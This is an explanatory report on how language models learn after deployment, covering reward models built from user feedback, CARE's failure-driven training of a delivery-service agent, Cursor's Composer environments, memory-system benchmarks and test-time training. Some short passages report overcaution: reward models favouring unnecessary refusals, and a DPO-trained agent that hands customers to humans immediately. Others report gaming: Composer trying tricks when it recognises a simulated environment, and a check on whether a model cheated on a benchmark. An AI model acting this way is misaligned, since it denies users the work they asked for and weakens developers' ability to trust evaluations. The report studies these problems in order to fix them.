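A reward model can score many answers to the same request even when the user saw only one, which solves one of Tab's problems. In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each prompt during training and learned from the best and worst. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs. The average rose only to 58.6 when the answers were generated once before training, so fresh data from the current model mattered here, as it does for Cursor.

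Some complaints are unfair, especially when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test cases where refusing was right, but rose from 72% to 97% on harmless requests. The corrections had therefore also made it favour unnecessary refusals. Evidently, a few hundred ratings can greatly increase or decrease how often a reward model favours refusing.

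The scale has another weakness. It treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, which it often is, but a chatbot trained on this reward for long enough might learn to prompt such questions by leaving out useful details.

Researchers also disagree about whether what users say in their complaints helps at all. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on such feedback improved scores on MTBench, a conversation benchmark, but not on a harder one. When a strong model used the feedback to rewrite answers, the results were not necessarily better than fresh answers from the same model.

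Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual evaluation hides the benefit of user feedback. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem the user had raised in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The researchers then asked a stronger model to choose the better answer in cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

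The exact figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human reviewers. A developer that relies on a language model to judge its updates could therefore reject some that solved users' problems. The check agreed well with reviewers on answers into which the researchers had inserted errors. On those answers, feedback also raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

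In the same study, a model classified only 48% of the feedback as applicable to anyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Training shared weights on that request could lead the model to give vegan recipes to users who didn't ask for them.

What users say and what they do can also teach a model different things. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found the two kinds of feedback complementary. Training on users' behaviour made an agent's recommendations much better, while training on their instructions in conversation made it better at resolving their concerns. Cursor's A/B test of Composer measured both by checking whether edits stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied replies.

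## Turning deployment records and failures into training tasks

A developer that trains on live reactions, as Cursor does, gets one attempt at each request and one reaction to it. A developer can instead turn real sessions into tasks that a model can practise on before the next release. The model can then attempt the same task many times, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an engineer whose company helped train Composer says 16 or 128 attempts are typical.

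Developers make training tasks from deployment traces, which are stored records of sessions that include the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and user reactions. Learning from traces is slower than live training, but it gives the developer time to check what the model will learn.

### From a session to a task

Suppose someone asks a coding agent why an online shop charges some customers twice, and the agent edits the wrong file. To turn this session into a training task, a developer would go through these steps:

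1. **Select the trace.** Most sessions went well or repeat a known problem, so the developer needs a way to pick out the useful ones.
2. **Find the failure.** The agent may have misread a log long before it edited the wrong file.
3. **Find the cause.** The model may have made a mistake, or a search tool may have given it an outdated file.
4. **Rebuild the starting state.** The code, the database and the tools have to be as they were when the agent began.
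5. **Write a check.** Here it could be a test that places an order and counts the charges.
6. **Remove private data.** Names, passwords and order details must not end up in the model's weights.
7. **Train.** The model practises on the task, or learns from a corrected version of its mistake.
8. **Test on separate cases.** Otherwise a better score may only mean that the model has memorised the correction.

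Finding the cause of a failure matters because training changes only the model. If a tool keeps returning the wrong file and the developer blames the model, training may teach the model to ignore the tool even after it works again.

### How CARE finds failures

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a system that takes a customer service agent through most of these steps. The agent works for Keeta, a food delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, in seven regions including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. It originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Keeta wanted to replace with a smaller model it could run and update itself.

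Keeta first trained the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT to imitate about 15,000 conversations from the existing system, after removing faulty conversations and balancing the rest by region and type of problem. This raised the share of simulated cases that the model handled correctly from 79.0% to 93.0%. But a separate inspection found mistakes in 6.42% of its simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% before this training and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The model had learned the company's procedures but not how to avoid the errors that arose when it acted on its own, and from then on Keeta trained it on the model's own failures.

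An outside frontier model continuously inspects live conversations to find those failures. It first scores each conversation for suspicion. The most suspicious ones get a detailed analysis, as do some borderline cases and a sample of rare or apparently harmless ones, so that failures missed by the first check can still be found. The analysis has to support each conclusion with evidence from the trace. An independent reviewer then challenges the conclusions without seeing which version of the agent handled the conversation or how earlier checks scored it. Only confirmed failures can enter training, and unclear cases count as neither good nor bad.

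In one confirmed failure, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for desserts but received no confirmation. The agent looked up an older order from a different shop and reported that it had been delivered. The customer said it was the wrong order. The agent acknowledged the correction but then displayed the old order again, and the customer clicked to confirm it. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human, and the agent never checked the dessert order.

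In another conversation, the agent followed the company's rules even though it never gave a frustrated customer the refund status they kept asking for. The software had not identified the order, and in that situation the rules only allowed the agent to ask the customer to choose an order. The first review rejected the analysis of this case, and a second review concluded that the agent had behaved correctly.

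### Deciding what to repair

In the dessert case, the tool that identifies orders had also returned the old order, so the model may not have been the only cause. To separate such causes, Jiang and colleagues replay the case where possible, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If they cannot isolate the cause, they leave it marked as unknown. Otherwise the remedy depends on where the fault lies:

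| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Model | Train it on a corrected decision |
| Business rules or prompt | Rewrite them |
| Tools or other software around the model | Repair the software |
| The inspection itself | Recalibrate it and discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure, such as a timeout | Restore the service and record no verdict |

If the first fault is in a tool, the whole case goes to the people who maintain the tool, even if the model also made mistakes later. The model based those later decisions on false information, so they are poor examples to learn from.

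*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a similar division of work in another customer support system. A checking agent compares operators' replies with the company's documents and customer records, then lists missing documents, data and service rules. Specialists fill these gaps, and the checking agent runs again on new conversations. Deployment traces can therefore improve a service without any training.

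When the model is at fault, CARE cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision:

$$t^* = \min\{t : a_t \notin \mathcal{A}^*(h_t, c)\}$$

Here a is the agent's action at step t, h is everything visible to the model at that step, c is the rules and tools in force, and A* is the set of acceptable actions. The training example contains only what was visible to the model at step t*. It omits everything after the mistake because a correct decision would have led to a different conversation.

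Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the smallest change that would correct the decision. It can use what happened later to recognise the mistake, but the correction must not contain anything the agent could not have known at the time. Suppose a tool reported only that a courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing it. The correction can remove the unsupported claim, but it can't add the order's real status if that only appeared later. A separate verifier must accept the correction on every point, including whether it follows the rules that applied when the agent made the decision.

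In training, the current model makes the decision again. A frozen copy of the same model, which can also see the diagnosis and the correction, provides a target probability for each token of the new answer. This is a form of self-distillation. The last round used only 280 corrections, partly because Jiang and colleagues limit how many examples of the same common mistake they include. They keep corrections based on outdated rules because each example includes the rules that applied at the time, and they want the model to follow whatever rules it receives.

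CARE avoids rebuilding the environment for training, because the model only has to redo one decision from a recorded input. The starting point is therefore exact. But training doesn't include the consequences of the new decision, so the model gets no practice at recovering from a mistake or finishing a long conversation.

### Testing and promotion

Each candidate handles 559 simulated cases based on the company's current rules. One model plays the customer, with only the information a real customer would have, while a separate program tracks orders and refunds. The agent passes if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the order in the right state. Saying it issued a refund doesn't count unless it did. The outside model then inspects the same conversations for mistakes the pass/fail check may have missed.

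The two results form a combined score:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\big[\text{Acc} + (100 - R)\big]$$

Acc is the percentage of cases passed and R is the percentage with a confirmed failure. A candidate must score at least as high as the version in use. Keeta then compares the candidate with GPT-5.4 on live traffic, and a person must approve the replacement.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
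|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| Round 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| Round 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| Round 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| Round 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| Round 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |

Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars, and each version served customers alongside GPT-5.4. After five rounds, the model had caught up with GPT-5.4. Its final lead of 1.73 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), which implies a margin of error of about five points either way. The first version trailed by eight points and still became the basis for the second, so early versions evidently did not have to match GPT-5.4's satisfaction in the live comparison.

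The fall in confirmed failures is large, but almost all of it came in the first and last rounds. The final failure rate of 1.97% is 11 of 559 cases. Keeta also chose that version from four variants tested on the same cases, which makes the result look slightly better. The other three had failure rates between 1.79% and 2.87%, so the choice explains little of the advantage over GPT-5.4. Engineers also fixed the surrounding software between rounds, so training the model may not account for the whole trend.

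A more serious concern is that the same inspection procedure found the failures used in training and counted the failures in the final test. The cases were different, but the model could have learned what this procedure flags. The pass rate depends more on what the agent did and how the order ended up, and it rose by only 1.1 points over the five rounds. Customer satisfaction provides some independent evidence of improvement, though few customers leave ratings.

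Fully replacing GPT-5.4 cut the cost per customer service order by 70.5% and the median reply time by 27.7%. The cost calculation includes the remaining use of GPT-5.4, the other machines, and the chips that run the new model. It excludes research, extra staff and, apparently, the cost of using an outside model to inspect conversations.

### Why the training method mattered

Jiang and colleagues also tried two more common ways to learn from the same 280 corrections. Both started from the fourth version and had the same training budget as self-distillation.

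Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the corrected text, produced a model that called tools without stopping. It failed an initial check on a single case and was not run on the full test. Preference training with DPO, which trains the model to favour the corrected decision over the original, produced a model that transferred customers to a human in its first turn. It passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% after self-distillation.

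The DPO model's rate of confirmed failures was 1.88%, slightly lower than that of the version Keeta released, but an agent that gives up immediately has few chances to make a mistake. Keeta therefore needed to count completed cases as well as failures. Composer similarly avoided risky edits by asking questions.

The collapse probably happened because a few hundred fixed texts were too few to guide changes to all of the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning had worked well earlier with about fifty times as much data. Self-distillation changes the model less, because the frozen copy's predictions match the model's on most tokens and differ mainly where the correction matters. Smaller updates, or a mixture of corrections and old conversations, might have prevented the collapse with the other two methods, but the comparison didn't include either.

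### How much the model improved itself

Jiang and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement but acknowledge that it is not autonomous. The in-house model supplies the conversations and acts as its own teacher during training. An outside frontier model finds the failures, diagnoses them and writes the corrections. People repair tools and rules, review some unclear cases and approve each release.

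The outside model's judgment of what the agent should have done shapes the training, though its wording is never a direct training target. CARE is therefore good evidence that a company can use a stronger model to improve a cheaper one from deployment traces. It doesn't show whether a frontier developer could do the same with its best model, which has no stronger model to correct it. More of the correction would then have to come from human experts or hard evidence, such as a failed test.

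Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the in-house model try writing its own corrections, which would be one step towards independence. They would keep inspection and verification separate, because a model that judges its own work could reinforce its errors.

### Composer 2's simulated sessions

Programming tasks are easier to replay than conversations with customers, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large system for replaying them. Cursor chose the mix of training tasks to match what its users most commonly request, but the report doesn't say that individual tasks come from users' sessions.

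Composer trains with the same tools it uses in the product, connected to a separate copy of Cursor's servers. Each attempt runs in a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer with its own files and browser. Cursor can save or copy this machine partway through an attempt, and each cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of them. The model attempts each task several times but never returns to it. As training continues, Cursor selects more tasks that required many steps or a lot of reasoning.

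The reward depends on coding style and communication as well as whether the code works. It also penalises habits such as leaving items unfinished on a to-do list the model wrote. Cursor added some of these rewards after noticing new problems during training, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that an environment needs three parts: the software that carries out the model's commands, the simulated computer where those commands run, and the reward. The computer is the hardest to reproduce. For example, testing a change to a database requires a running database. Cursor doesn't buy environments, because GitHub has a huge supply of code and a model can install what each project needs.

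Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. By then, the model was solving most of its training problems, so it had little left to learn from them. One way to make harder tasks is to have an agent delete a feature from a working project that has many tests, while keeping the rest of the project working. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and its reward comes from the tests for that feature.

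This method doesn't require a failed session or a human-written check. But Cursor doesn't report how many of the generated tasks were usable, or how much they improved the model apart from other changes to it. Yields can be low. The GitHub pipeline described earlier kept fewer than 5% of its proposed code changes.

Cursor also uses session data more directly. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents worked together.

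### Does CursorBench track actual use?

Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led to it, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). The finished code can then show what the engineer wanted, even if the request was vague.

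In one task, an engineer complains that a process reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with a log full of irrelevant warnings and trace the problem to a fault in another program. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes a task that consists of an error message and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will question the user's diagnosis.

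These tasks look much more like real work than those in SWE-bench, a widely used public benchmark based on GitHub issues. The typical CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The typical request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The benchmark also separates Composer 1.5 from Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, by eight points, although the two score within a point of each other on the multilingual version of SWE-bench.

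This shows that CursorBench measures something different, but not that it measures usefulness to customers. Cursor argues that public benchmarks match real use only loosely, but its technical report doesn't report how closely CursorBench scores correlate with real use. Cursor's engineers may also ask for different things from other programmers. A better test would check whether customers keep more of the edits made by models that score higher on CursorBench.

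Keeping the test separate from training has also been difficult. An old copy of Cursor's own code accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed this after the technical report had claimed that tasks from internal sessions completely avoid contamination. Cursor has removed the code from the data for future models.

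### What traces, simulations and judges miss

Traces contain only what people already ask a model to do. If programmers expect an agent to fail at redesigning a large system, few of them will ask, and the model's developer will have few such sessions to learn from. People delegate more as models improve. CursorBench began with edits and bug fixes, and Cursor has since added planning, code review and long-running jobs to keep up with what programmers delegate. Traces are therefore a good source of tasks slightly beyond a model's current ability, but AI developers still have to invent some of the tasks that nobody would yet trust it with.

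Rebuilt environments also differ from the originals in ways that affect a model's behaviour. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Composer sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries tricks that it doesn't use in the real product. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model playing the user adds its own errors. CARE depends on such a simulated customer for its tests, and its designers have not yet measured how closely the simulation matches real conversations.

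Finally, an automatic check can be wrong. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since this sample included only failed problems. A flawed test does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training makes the model less likely to produce the correct solutions that the test rejects. CARE's judgments about who caused a failure carry a similar risk, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often those judgments are right.

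Reading some of the transcripts is a useful safeguard. When Claude Fable 5 scored suspiciously well on CursorBench, Cursor's staff read its reasoning on the hardest tasks to check whether it was cheating. According to Anthropic, they concluded that the model had genuinely solved problems that earlier models could not.

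## Learning on the job through memory, with the weights unchanged

A model can also improve between releases without training if the software around it saves lessons from past sessions and adds them to the model's input later. A lesson can take effect in the next session, and removing a bad one is as easy as deleting a line of text. But the model benefits only if the software saves useful lessons and supplies them when they are relevant.

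### Four forms of memory

Suppose a manager tells a customer service agent that refunds above £200 need approval. The simplest system keeps the full history in context, so the model rereads the manager's message before each reply. When the context fills up, the software has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed, and its coding agent Codex can now keep notes instead. Even before the context is full, the model may overlook one message about refunds among thousands of lines about other things.

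With notes, the model writes down the rule about refunds, and the software shows it the notes at every later step. Notes are much shorter than the full history, but the model has to judge in advance what will matter later. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark in which models learn a board game, relies on such notes. An outside audit found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Models can also overuse notes. According to the forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a note about an apple when it is irrelevant, while Claude ignores it.

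Mem0 is a retrieval system. It extracts facts from each session, compares them with the facts it already holds, and adds, revises or deletes entries. Before each new step, it searches the store and gives the model only the entries it ranks as most relevant. The store can therefore grow far larger than the model's context window, but the search can miss an entry the model needs. If a customer writes "I want my money back for the sofa", the search might return ten facts about sofas and not the refund rule.

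ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains a set of instructions called a playbook. After each task, it adds or edits scored entries, and the model uses the updated playbook on the next task. ACE makes small edits because repeatedly rewriting a whole document tends to erase details. Small edits may not be enough, though. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested ACE and similar methods and found that updating memory as experience arrived led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than processing all the experience at once.

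### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs on 301 problems in six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In each task, systems must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share a hidden structure that a model can't know from training, and feedback from earlier problems must help with later ones. Two or three experts in the domain then checked that each task was realistic and learnable. These requirements exclude a simple sequence of problems from existing benchmarks, where a stronger model could score well without learning anything from earlier problems.

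A high score could still come from a strong model rather than from learning. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with memory and once starting every problem from scratch, and calculate the gain:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}$$

The two averages are the system's rewards with and without memory, and r_max is the highest possible reward. On a task with a maximum reward of 1, a system that averages 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it has captured 25% of the available gain.

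In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. Nobody tells it how the database works, and the table and column names are deliberately obscure. For example, the column "vrf" in the table "g2_reviews" records whether an electronics purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 queries before each answer, and the reward for a correct answer is 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries it used. An agent that remembers the right table and column can count verified purchases with one query and get 0.93, while one that needs three queries gets 0.80.

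After question 20, the database changes. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so an agent that relies on its memory gets an outdated price and no error message. Another table gets a new name and loses some of its rows. A good memory system now has to discard some of what it learned and keep the rest. Asawa and colleagues often saw models keep relying on early, mistaken conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

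The table shows how the main designs did across all six domains. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and compacts it when necessary.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Reward relative to GPT-5.4 without memory | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
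| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Full history with Sonnet 4.6 did best, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping the full history. This is clearly true of ACE. In the radio task, full history raised GPT-5.4's total score from about 20 to 46 out of 90, while ACE raised it by 0.02. But Mem0 matched full history on gain with the same model, and the margins of error, about 6 and 9 points, are too wide to show a difference in reward either.

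The best system's 25.4% also understates how well it did, because capturing all of the gain in the database task would require answering every question, including the first, correctly without a single query. A large gain can reflect a poor starting point. In the disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the largest gain and the lowest reward of the 12 systems tested, because it did even worse without the notes.

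Memory sometimes made results much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 poker hands without memory, but only 115 with notes. The opponent changed strategy several times, so notes about one strategy may have misled the model about the next. The same kind of notes produced the largest gain of any system in the sales task, where growth rates stayed constant and a written rule was therefore much more useful.

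### Keeping old lessons while learning new ones

Asawa and colleagues distinguish retaining from adapting by when the gain appears. Only older lessons can help on the first problem after conditions change, but on later problems the system also has fresh feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with notes retained the most but adapted less well. Full history and Claude Code adapted best. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, showed almost no benefit from older lessons right after a change.

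One agent in the sales task adapted too readily. After a score of 0.945, it concluded it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. The next score was 0.936, so it concluded it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

An agent in the disease task had the opposite problem. It had useful evidence from earlier studies, but in the fifteenth study it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply and gave them all the same estimate. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four requirements: preserving a lesson, retrieving it, using it, and getting a better result from it. Better storage wouldn't have helped this agent, because it failed to use the evidence it had.

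How much memory helps also depends on how closely later tasks resemble earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which parts of earlier solutions were useful in later ones. It was clear from these sequences which memory designs adapted well, but the designs were hard to tell apart on ordinary sequences, where nobody had arranged any overlap. Gains on ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks were often small, and memory sometimes made results worse.

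*SCLATE* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Over 30 simulated workdays, agents with memory outscored the same agents without it, for every memory set-up and all ten models tested. Adding a dedicated memory system to an agent's built-in memory helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### Newer models and mixed work

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems in late November 2026, but some of its figures differ from the paper's. With GPT-5.4, the gain is 22.4% for Mem0, 18.9% for full history, and 15.6% for notes, which is double the paper's figure for notes. The order of the middle ranks is evidently not settled.

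Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, tested newer models on the same six tasks. They added a seventh task of 97 banking conversations and shuffled all seven together, which is closer to how work reaches a deployed agent. They compared four memory setups: no memory, one shared history, a separate history for each kind of problem, and a choice among five memory systems for each kind. In the last two, the model sorted the problems into kinds itself, without labels.

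| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Choice of memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The numbers are average rewards, with a maximum of 1. A single shared history, which did best in the original benchmark, gave almost no improvement this time, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no memory. Most of the improvement came from separating the histories, and choosing among memory systems added less. The full arrangement also cost 65–72% less than a shared history because the model read less irrelevant text.

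Part of this advantage may come from the separate histories having more total space. Philip and colleagues limited the shared history to 100,000 tokens but allowed the separate histories 100,000 each, so the shared one had to discard old material sooner. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) better isolates the effect of relevance. In a sequence of code repairs, the researchers kept the learned skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill useful for one kind of repair improved or harmed overall performance.

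The newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, were good at sorting the problems. When the researchers instead assigned problems by their true source, with a memory system chosen in advance for each, reward rose by 0.014 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.008 for Opus 5, compared with about 0.07 for the other two models.

Philip and colleagues also found that an agent could have looked up answers in the original coding task, because the task's first release left later fixes in the project's version history and installed the official tests before the agent started. They closed both gaps, so their coding results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

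### Learning from verdicts and corrections

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports the closest test of memory as on-the-job learning. In each task, an agent handles requests from a simulated bank customer and can search about 700 policy documents. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent attempts all 97 tasks once per round, for four rounds.

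The version without memory searches the documents but starts each conversation afresh. In the other two versions, the agent reviews each conversation after it ends and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store it can search in later conversations. In one of these, the agent is told only whether it succeeded, and after a failure it is allowed to record what to avoid but not to guess at the right action. In the other, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

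| Average success rate over four attempts | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading the other model's finished store | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 solved tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Of the 84 tasks Mistral Large had never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. With memory, a model can use the content of a correction directly, and here a single correction was often enough.

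New rules could also interfere with tasks the model had already solved. Mistral Large repeated 88% of its successes in the next round when it learned from verdicts, but only 65% when it learned from corrections. The two rates cover different sets of tasks, because the verdict-only version had fewer successes to repeat.

The stores worked across models too. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's rules than it had with its own, even in its fourth round, when it solved 24%. A company that switches models could therefore keep much of what its agents have learned, whereas updating one model's weights usually doesn't help a different model.

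The study has weaknesses. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, they ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct. More importantly, the same 97 tasks came back every round. They argue that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. But by late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, and first attempts were only slightly better than without memory (9 successes against 6 for Mistral Large, and 26 against 22 for Sonnet 5). The agents learned to handle requests they had seen before but showed little sign of getting better at banking in general. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. That may be true of a lot of office work, and memory would still be valuable there.

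Corrections helped less in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which covers 120 professional tasks, each with five increasingly advanced levels. Letting agents revise a failed submission after detailed feedback raised the share of levels they passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. Some of that gain must come from having a second attempt. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels.

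### Why models can't keep everything in context

Full history worked well on sequences of a few dozen problems, but months of work would take up far more space. As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* works out their size for Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model in Patel's example. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values containing 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

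$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

This is Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits. The weights hold 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}$$

Dividing the first figure by the second gives Patel's ratio of 35 million. This ratio fairly measures how much more room a token takes up in context, but not how much more information about it is available to the model. A token takes only about 17 bits to write down, so its keys and values are about 150,000 times larger than the text. Patel's six months of work, or 26 million tokens, would take up about 8 terabytes as keys and values but about 55 megabytes as text.

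Storing the record is therefore easy, but the model slows down when it has to consult all of it at once. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) reports that a small Llama model generates text 77 times more slowly overall with 128,000 tokens of context than with 1,000. This is a good reason to use notes and retrieval, which keep the record as text and load only a small part of it. Hazy Research instead trains a much smaller set of keys and values in advance for material that many users share, such as a company's code. Test-time training goes further and, as NVIDIA describes it, compresses the context into the weights.

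### Can notes pass on a skill?

Patel doubts that any of this can replace learning in the weights. In the saxophone comparison, as StationLM quotes it, he doesn't think any text the students could write would let the next student play well on the first try. The bank study shows that notes can pass on rules, such as which form to submit, even between different models, but knowing a rule like that is not much like playing an instrument.

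Epoch AI's board game is a better test. Earthborne Rangers is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and playing well takes tactical judgment as well as knowledge of the rules. Models play the opening part repeatedly and can take notes between games. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that scores stayed flat even over 30 games. The researchers then gave the models an experienced player's advice, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21 and left them far below that player's score of 20. This fits Patel's view well, since the models did poorly even with good notes written by someone else. But a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the problem was the quality of the text.

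The results had changed by October. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten games to learn from instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to more capable models taking better notes. Patel's claim about the first try may still be right, but notes can improve play over several games. The newer models gained this ability through ordinary training before release, and their weights did not change during the games.

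Plain notes lose some information. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments whose rules the model has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The lost information was evidently important, but the model could recover it without any change to its weights.

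Practice with notes may also soon stop improving performance. Epoch AI tried giving models 18 games instead of ten, but dropped the longer runs in September because the extra games had little effect.

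## Writing experience into the weights

A developer can use experience to change the weights instead of saving lessons as notes. The lessons then take up no space in the context, and they may help with problems that no note describes. One method, test-time training, updates some of the weights while the model reads its input. Another, self-distillation, trains a model to do on its own what it can already do with help.

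### Updating the weights while reading

An ordinary language model attends to every earlier token to produce each new one, which makes long inputs slow. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that attends to only the last 8,000 tokens and stores information from earlier ones in its weights.

The model reads in blocks of about 1,000 tokens. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and at the end of the block it takes one training step to reduce its prediction errors:

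$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{block } i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

W is the weights that change, ℓ is the prediction error on a token, b is the number of tokens in a block, and η is the step size. This inner update is the same operation as pretraining, applied to the user's document. The model takes about 128 such steps on an input of 128,000 tokens. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

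Ordinary pretraining is poor preparation for this, because it looks for weights that predict well as they are, and not for weights that improve quickly after a few steps. Tandon and colleagues therefore added an outer stage of training before release. It treats every training document as if a user had supplied it, runs the inner updates, and then adjusts the starting weights, W₀, to lower the average error along the way:

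$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{block } i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

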